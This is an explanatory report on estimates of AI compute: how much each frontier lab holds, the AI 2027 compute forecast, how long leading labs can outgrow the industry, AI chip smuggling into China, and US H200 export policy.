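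Epoch then divides each year's new power among Nvidia's chip models, in the proportions Nvidia was selling them about three months earlier. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts of IT power, while a GB200 needs about 2,090 but does 2.5 times as much computation. 1,950 MW would have powered 1.3 million H100e if OpenAI had used only H100s, or 2.4 million if it had used only GB200s. Epoch's mix gives 1.74 million, with a 90% interval of 1.25–2.19 million.

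Epoch also estimates OpenAI's compute from its spending on cloud compute, which was reportedly $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch uses these totals to estimate how fast OpenAI was spending at the end of 2025, then divides that rate by the price of renting one H100e for a year. The result is 1.64 million H100e, 6% below the power-based figure. This agreement is good evidence because the power and spending figures come from different disclosures. The methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when spending gives 506,000 H100e and power gives 384,000. Epoch uses the power-based figures because they need fewer assumptions.

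### The other labs

Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, shares its parent's chips with search, advertising and cloud customers. Epoch's estimate has three factors:

4.98 million H100e owned × 0.69 running × 0.46 allocated to DeepMind ≈ 1.58 million H100e

The middle factor allows for deployment lag, and the last is largely judgement. Google has said that about half of its AI compute serves its cloud business. Epoch guesses that DeepMind's models use 35% of that half and that DeepMind gets 57% of the other half, for an average of 46%. The plausible range for this average is 32–67%, which by itself moves the estimate between 1.1 million and 2.3 million.

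Some evidence suggests that DeepMind uses a large share of Google's compute. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent almost $17 billion in 2025 on a category that consists mainly of shared AI research, compared with OpenAI's research budget of $19 billion. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training work alone took about 40% of Google's compute. But if half of the compute serves cloud customers, that would leave only 10% for the Gemini chatbot, search, advertising and everything else, so the estimate is probably too high or measures something different.

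The method for Meta Superintelligence Labs, which develops Meta's most advanced models, is similar. Epoch estimates that 74% of Meta's 2.31 million H100e were running and that the lab had about 52% of those, then adds a small amount of rented compute. Meta uses most of the rest to recommend posts and advertisements. It doesn't disclose the split, and Epoch calls its range for the lab's share, 33–80%, "vibe-sy". Meta did say that it was building a cluster of 100,000 H100s to train frontier models, which gives a rough minimum for 2024.

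SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is the best documented of the five. Its Colossus 1 data centre near Memphis had 200,000 Hopper and 30,000 Blackwell GPUs at the end of 2025, and Colossus 2 had at least 110,000 GB200s. Together they equal about 554,000 H100e. Epoch used SpaceX's S-1, filed in May 2026, to put an upper bound on how much compute the lab also rented. SpaceX's spending on "infrastructure" and "cloud computing" for AI rose by about $1.8 billion in 2025, but much of that was probably for equipment. Epoch concludes that cloud rental cost $1–2 billion a year, enough to rent 57,000–114,000 H100e at $2 an hour each.

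For Anthropic at the end of 2025, Epoch starts from a reported 1.4 GW of power. It assumes that about half of this ran Trainium2 chips, which provide about 754 H100e per megawatt, and that the rest ran Nvidia chips and TPUs, which provide about 977. This gives 1.19 million H100e. The total is at least compatible with the 500,000–700,000 H100e of Trainium2 that Epoch believes Anthropic was using at two Amazon sites. Nobody has published Anthropic's power for 2024, so Epoch used Anthropic's cloud spending. At the end of that year, Anthropic was spending about $3.6 billion a year, enough to rent 209,000 H100e at $1.95 an hour each.

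| Lab | End of 2024, H100e (90% interval) | End of 2025, H100e (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 (276,000–485,000) | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 (214,000–775,000) | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55 million) |
| Anthropic | 209,000 (145,000–298,000) | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72 million) |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 (124,000–480,000) | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64 million) |
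| SpaceXAI | 203,000 (171,000–237,000) | 635,000 (587,000–787,000) |

The SpaceXAI figure for 2025 comes from Epoch's published model. In its September announcement, Epoch AI gave 615,000, a difference well within the interval.

The 2025 medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the roughly 16 million then running. OpenAI and DeepMind are too close to rank confidently. Anthropic's apparent 5.7-fold growth in a year is doubtful because one of the two figures is based on spending and the other on power.

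The comparison between OpenAI and Anthropic also depends partly on how to count the compute used to run their models on other companies' platforms. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models this way, and Anthropic pays for the compute. Epoch therefore counts that compute as Anthropic's and estimates that it made up roughly 10% of the company's total. Microsoft sold OpenAI's models in a similar way, but Microsoft paid for the compute, so OpenAI's total probably excludes it. Including it could raise OpenAI's figure by up to 25%.

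### Anthropic's power and its spending

The 1.4 GW figure for Anthropic comes from a memo to investors by OpenAI, its main rival (Quartz, 2026). In the memo, OpenAI claimed a structural lead in computing and said Anthropic was short of capacity. OpenAI had a motive to make Anthropic look small, so any bias would probably make the figure too low.

Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, 42% as much as OpenAI, but its 1.4 GW of power capacity is 74% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI offers several possible explanations. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year and so paid for only a few months of it. Its Trainium chips and TPUs may be cheaper than Nvidia's, or need more power for the same work. Or the power and spending figures may be based on different accounting.

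Anthropic's S-1, filed in October 2026, can be used to test some of these figures. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic's S-1*, reports that the company spent $2.51 on compute and infrastructure per dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025, or about $0.9 billion on revenue of $376 million. In the second quarter of 2026 it spent 48 cents per dollar, or about $5.6 billion on revenue of $11.6 billion. That was four times as much as it spent a year earlier, implying about $1.4 billion in the second quarter of 2025.

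According to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026), Anthropic's bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. Subtracting the second-quarter bill leaves $3.3 billion for the first quarter. If spending grew steadily between the known quarters, Anthropic spent about $1.9 billion and $2.5 billion in the last two quarters of 2025. That makes the 2025 total about $6.7 billion, so the reported $6.8 billion looks right.

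Timing explains little of the gap. On the same assumption, Anthropic was spending at a rate of about $11.4 billion a year by the end of December 2025, and OpenAI at about $24.5 billion if its spending also grew steadily. That puts Anthropic's rate at 47% of OpenAI's, not much above the 42% for the whole year. Differences in power efficiency don't explain much either, since Epoch's estimates imply about 865 H100e per megawatt for Anthropic and 890 for OpenAI.

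The remaining explanations are cheaper chips, different accounting or an error in OpenAI's memo. If Epoch's estimate of 1.19 million H100e is right, Anthropic paid about $1.10 per H100e-hour, compared with about $1.60 for OpenAI. This is possible. SemiAnalysis estimates that a TPUv7 costs 44% less per hour to own and run than a GB200, though Google and Amazon may not have passed such savings on to Anthropic. If Anthropic paid $1.30–1.60, the range SemiAnalysis found for Nvidia chips on long contracts in August 2025, its spending would have bought only 0.8–1.0 million H100e. Judging by its spending, Anthropic's compute is more likely to be in the lower part of Epoch's interval.

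Anthropic expects to have more than 3.5 GW of capacity by the end of 2026, according to 金融界's *Anthropic招股文件显示，2026年底算力规模预计超3.5吉瓦* (2026), an AI-written summary of the filing published on a Chinese financial news site. This does not establish how much capacity it had in December 2025.

Working backwards from 2026 spending would not help, because Anthropic now pays much higher prices. It spent $9.9 billion on compute in the third quarter. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that about $5.0 billion of that went on short-term commitments, which cost "significantly more" than its multi-year contracts. Anthropic also rents Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month. The size of the Colossus 2 part is unclear, but according to Epoch AI, Google agreed in a similar deal to pay SpaceX $920 million a month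 for about 280,000 H100e. That is about $4.50 per H100e-hour, four times what Anthropic seems to have paid in 2025.

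## How are the estimates used in forecasting and in policy?

Forecasters project the compute stock forward to estimate the amount of AI development that companies could do in later years. Analysts of US export controls use the same figures to estimate how much computing power China has, and how much a proposed sale would add.

### The AI 2027 forecast

AI 2027 is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research and surpass humans by the end of 2027. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimates the hardware behind it. It puts the world's stock of AI compute at 10 million H100 equivalents (H100e) in March 2025 and projects 100 million by December 2027, growing by a factor of about 2.25 each year.

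That rate is the product of two others. Dean expected computing power per unit area of silicon to grow 1.35 times a year, following a trend Epoch AI had measured, and the total area of AI chips to grow 1.65 times a year. The second rate depends on packaging and high-bandwidth memory. Dean assumed that suppliers would double their capacity for both each year, then divided that growth by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make.

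In the scenario, the stock of compute limits how many AI researchers a company can run. Dean calculated that by the end of 2027 the leading company could use 6% of its compute to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each thinking 50 times as fast as a human. This calculation depends on the scenario's assumptions about AI progress as well as on the forecast of the stock, which is mostly independent of those assumptions.

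| End of year | Dean, H100e | Epoch AI, H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 million | 1.6 million |
| 2024 | 8.5 million | 6.7 million |
| 2025 | 18 million | 20 million |
| 2026 | 40 million | 49 million (extrapolated) |
| 2027 | 100 million | 123 million (extrapolated) |

Dean's figure for the end of 2025 was only 10% below Epoch's because two errors partly cancelled out. Judging by Epoch's data, Dean started with too high an estimate and expected the stock to roughly double in 2025, when it tripled. Some of the difference in starting estimates arises because Epoch leaves out many older chips.

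The extrapolated figures are based on the assumption that quarterly sales will keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI reported in October 2026. If they do, the stock will pass 100 million H100e in about October 2027, slightly earlier than Dean predicted.

Dean also expected the leading lab's share of the stock to grow by a factor of about 1.5 a year, so that its compute would grow by a factor of 3.4 a year. In the forecast, OpenAI's share of the world's compute rises from 5% at the end of 2024 to 20% at the end of 2027. At a constant growth rate, its share would have been about 8% at the end of 2025. Epoch estimates that OpenAI had just under 9% of all chips sold by then.

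### How long can the leading labs outgrow the industry?

A lab's share of the world's compute can't rise forever. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, Epoch AI considers a case in which the top two labs start with a combined 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. Their combined share then grows by a third each year and reaches about 80% within five years.

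More generally, if labs start with a share s, and g and w are the yearly growth factors for the labs and the world, then

years until the share reaches 100% = ln(1 ÷ s) ÷ ln(g ÷ w)

With g = 4 and w = 3, a starting share of 22% gives 5.3 years. Epoch's estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2025 add up to 18% of the compute then running with a one-quarter deployment lag, which gives 5.9 years, or 24% with a two-quarter lag, which gives 4.9 years. The five leading labs together had about 38%, which gives 3.4 years. The squeeze would begin earlier than that, because Google and Meta also need chips for search, advertising and recommendations.

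The result depends even more on the growth rates. Starting from 22%, the labs would take almost ten years if their compute grew 3.5 times a year instead of 4. If their compute still grew fourfold a year but the world stock grew only 2.5 times a year, they would take just over three years.

Neither rate is well established. OpenAI has disclosed its power capacity for only three dates, and Epoch cautions that this is too little evidence for a stable trend. The world stock may also grow more slowly than it did in 2025. In May 2026 the hyperscalers' capital spending was growing about 70% a year, and AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Together these rates would make each year's additions about 2.2 times the previous year's.

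Some evidence suggests that the labs will keep growing quickly. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said in testimony that the company's compute bill for 2026 would be $50 billion, about three times the bill for 2025. Some outside forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic each to have 5–6 GW of capacity by the end of the year. Anthropic's October filing gave a lower figure of more than 3.5 GW, but this is still at least 2.5 times its reported capacity a year earlier.

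Once the labs use most of the world's compute, they can keep quadrupling their own only if the whole industry's compute also quadruples. If chips become 30% more cost-effective each year, quadrupling annual purchases of computing power requires about three times as much spending (4 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 3.1). Epoch says spending would have to more than double each year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, and considers this feasible only if AI dramatically accelerates economic growth.

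Otherwise the labs' compute would grow more slowly, but AI progress could continue. Even with constant spending, the labs would add to their stock of compute, chips would still improve, and labs could train new models on the hardware they already had.

### Chips smuggled into China

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China. Epoch's world total already includes chips smuggled into China, because the vendor sold them before they were smuggled. Smuggling therefore affects only the estimates of who has the compute.

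Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the number of smuggled chips in two ways, one based on chips leaving legitimate supply chains outside China and the other on sales of restricted chips inside China. Every smuggled chip should pass through both stages, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

For the first estimate, Epoch collected a dozen cases from indictments and news investigations. They involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. The smallest involves a student with six A100s, but two cases account for almost 90% of the computing power. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion, which Epoch converts to about 141,000 H100e. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, leaving 50,000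 (about 111,000 H100e) unaccounted for.

The true total could be lower than 282,000 H100e, because most of the allegations are unproven and some of the chips may never have reached China. The Supermicro indictment specifies only $510 million worth of servers that arrived, though it also alleges that most of the $2.5 billion worth were diverted there. Epoch's range runs from half to all of those servers and from none to all of Megaspeed's missing chips.

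Epoch then scales the total up to account for undetected smuggling. It assumes that investigators and journalists have found about 25% of diverted chips, partly by analogy with detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The resulting estimate is 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The detection rate is the largest source of uncertainty, and Epoch's range for it is 10% to 80%.

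The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells. Reporters had found dozens of sellers, so Epoch assumes there were 38–150 in 2024 and 20–200 in 2025. It assumes each sold between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, and more during the months in 2025 when the United States blocked exports of the H20. It also assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, and scales up the total to include the rest. This gives 700,000 H100e, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

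Epoch combined the two estimates, giving more weight to the first, and got a median of 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. This interval is probably somewhat too narrow. Averaging the simulated results narrowed it, which would be justified if the two estimates had unrelated errors. However, five of the cases appear in both sets of evidence, and some of the chips the Financial Times found on sale in China may have come from the Supermicro scheme.

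Epoch estimated that China had obtained roughly 1.2 million H100e from legal imports and its own factories. If another 660,000 were smuggled, smuggled chips would make up about a third of the total. That share would be about a fifth at the bottom of the interval and more than half at the top.

Earlier estimates were lower. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a plausible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. At the median, these chips made up about 10% of the training compute China acquired that year. ChinaTalk later made its own estimate for 2025.

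| Year | Earlier estimate, H100e (90% interval) | Epoch AI, H100e (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS: 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk: 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) |

Part of the difference comes from the assumed product mix. Epoch thinks smugglers moved fewer old A100s in 2024, and that about half of the chips they moved in 2025 were Blackwells. The agreement on the number of chips in 2024 (169,000 for Epoch and 136,000 for CNAS) is weak confirmation, because Epoch based its model of the Chinese market on CNAS's.

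Trade statistics provide a more independent check. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, September 2026) reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the Supermicro case's ratio of computing power to price, the $3.2 billion gap would buy about 180,000 H100e, roughly a quarter of Epoch's median. It would buy less if the recorded values included black-market mark-ups.

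Two countries' trade records can disagree for legitimate reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, and not every server contains AI chips. But smugglers mislabel shipments, so some chips would never appear in these records as servers. According to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026), the servers' paperwork listed them as electrical components.

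Nvidia long disputed that smuggling was happening. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to CyberScoop. Huang has since admitted that banned chips have leaked to China, according to a December 2026 headline on the news aggregator *Chips & compute*, from AIAIAI.FYI.

### How much compute does China have?

ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% interval from 1.8 to 4.8 million. Its median is about 14% of the 20 million H100e sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

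| Source of compute | ChinaTalk's estimate, H100e |
|---|---|
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 |
| Legal imports | 460,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 |
| Chips rented in other countries | 1,026,000 |

The first three rows, which cover chips inside China, add up to about 1.8 million H100e. Epoch's figures give almost the same total, but with more smuggled chips and fewer from other sources. The estimates share much of their data, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. A second ChinaTalk analyst worked from the computing power needed to train and run China's AI models and also got about 2.8 million. Even so, ChinaTalk says it is confident only in the order of magnitude.

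Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives another estimate, based on customs records and domestic production. It puts the share of all AI compute since 2022 that ended up in the United States at 72%, and the share in China at about 10%, including Chinese-made chips. Because the estimate counts chips by location, it leaves out those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### Should the United States sell H200s to China?

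In December 2025 the US government decided to allow exports of the H200, which has almost seven times the 8-bit computing power of the H20. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that opposed the sales, has used chip counts to estimate their effects.

IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) compares how much computing power the United States and China would gain from chips made in 2026. With no exports or smuggling, the United States would gain 21–49 times as much as China, depending on how much AI companies can use the fast 4-bit arithmetic on Blackwell chips. With unlimited H200 exports, it would gain 1.2–6.7 times as much, depending also on how many chips China bought.

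These ratios describe a single year's production. The gap in accumulated stocks is smaller, and Epoch's customs-based shares imply that the United States has about seven times as much compute as China. The lower end of IFP's range also assumes very large Chinese purchases, which chip counts alone can't predict.

A January 2026 rule limited the exports. Nvidia may send China at most half as many H200s as it has sold for use in the United States. Nobody publishes that number, so IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) started from Epoch's count of H100 and H200 sales:

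4.3 million chips × ½ that were H200s × ¾ used in the US × ½ allowed by the rule ≈ 806,000

IFP puts the limit at 787,500 chips, which corresponds to 4.2 million sales. IFP guessed the share of H200s because Epoch counts the H100 and H200 together. If H200s made up 40% of the sales, the limit would be about 645,000, and at 60% it would be about 968,000. IFP therefore treats about 1 million as a ceiling. It estimates that this many chips would provide about four times as much computing power as China could manufacture in 2026.

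The rule also forbids exports that would delay orders from US customers. IFP found little evidence that selling H200s already in Nvidia's inventory would cause delays. In Epoch's data, combined H100 and H200 sales fell from 791,000 chips in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. However, the price of renting an H200 rose from about $3.20 to $4.00 an hour during 2025, so some US companies might have bought more at a lower price.

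Making new H200s, however, uses scarce memory that could go into better chips. An H200 uses six stacks of high-bandwidth memory and a B200, a Blackwell chip, uses eight. The memory for 100,000 H200s could therefore supply 75,000 B200s, which together would have 1.7 times the computing power of the H200s. This is the largest possible loss, since it assumes that memory makers can't increase production at all.

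IFP estimates that Blackwell offers about 1.7 times the H200's inference performance per dollar, though it could be up to five times as cost-effective for large models that have to answer quickly. Nvidia advertises 30 times the inference performance, which would put the H200 too far behind to matter much. IFP divides that figure by 2 for the different number formats, 3.5 for better networking and 2.5 for price.

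Nvidia also has a strategic argument for selling abroad. In June 2025, a spokesperson told reporters that running the world's cloud services on American infrastructure rather than foreign competitors' promotes US security and helps the country set AI standards (Fudzilla, 2025). IFP replies that US sales would do little to hold back Huawei, because Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand and the Chinese government is likely to reserve part of the market for domestic suppliers.

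There is evidence for both positions. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's leading source of computing power, at least on paper, after official Nvidia exports paused. But Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, far too little to replace it in world markets. And when the United States lifted its restrictions on H20 exports in July 2025, China restricted imports of the chip.

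### Finding where chips are and who rents them

Analysts can use vendor revenue to estimate roughly how many chips exist, but export controls apply to particular chips and customers. Nvidia may sell a chip to a server manufacturer, which sells it to a cloud company in Malaysia, which rents it to a customer in China. Nvidia's accounts don't show the sale to the cloud company or the rental to the Chinese customer.

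Fortune (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, built AI models on Nvidia servers there, and planned to take the models home. As of April 2026, US rules generally allowed Chinese companies to rent chips abroad, so Epoch excluded such rentals from its smuggling estimate. ChinaTalk estimates them at 600,000 to 1.8 million H100e. It asked the four major American cloud providers how much of their compute serves Chinese companies, and none would say.

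A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers part of this gap. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The possibility of new controls had already affected investment in Malaysia. On 13 November, Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, cited banking executives as saying that about half of the financing deals for planned data centres there had stalled.

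Enforcing the rule requires information about customers. ChinaTalk wants the government to make cloud companies verify and report who rents their chips. CNAS recommends that exporters notify the government whenever a controlled chip is exported, re-exported or sold to a new owner. CNAS also wants chip designers to add software that lets an owner prove that a chip isn't in China. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) describes growing interest in such location checks among US policymakers.

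Location checks could expose cases like Megaspeed's, where the number of chips imported didn't match the number Nvidia found. They wouldn't identify a Chinese company using a data centre in Malaysia, because the chips would be where their owner said they were.
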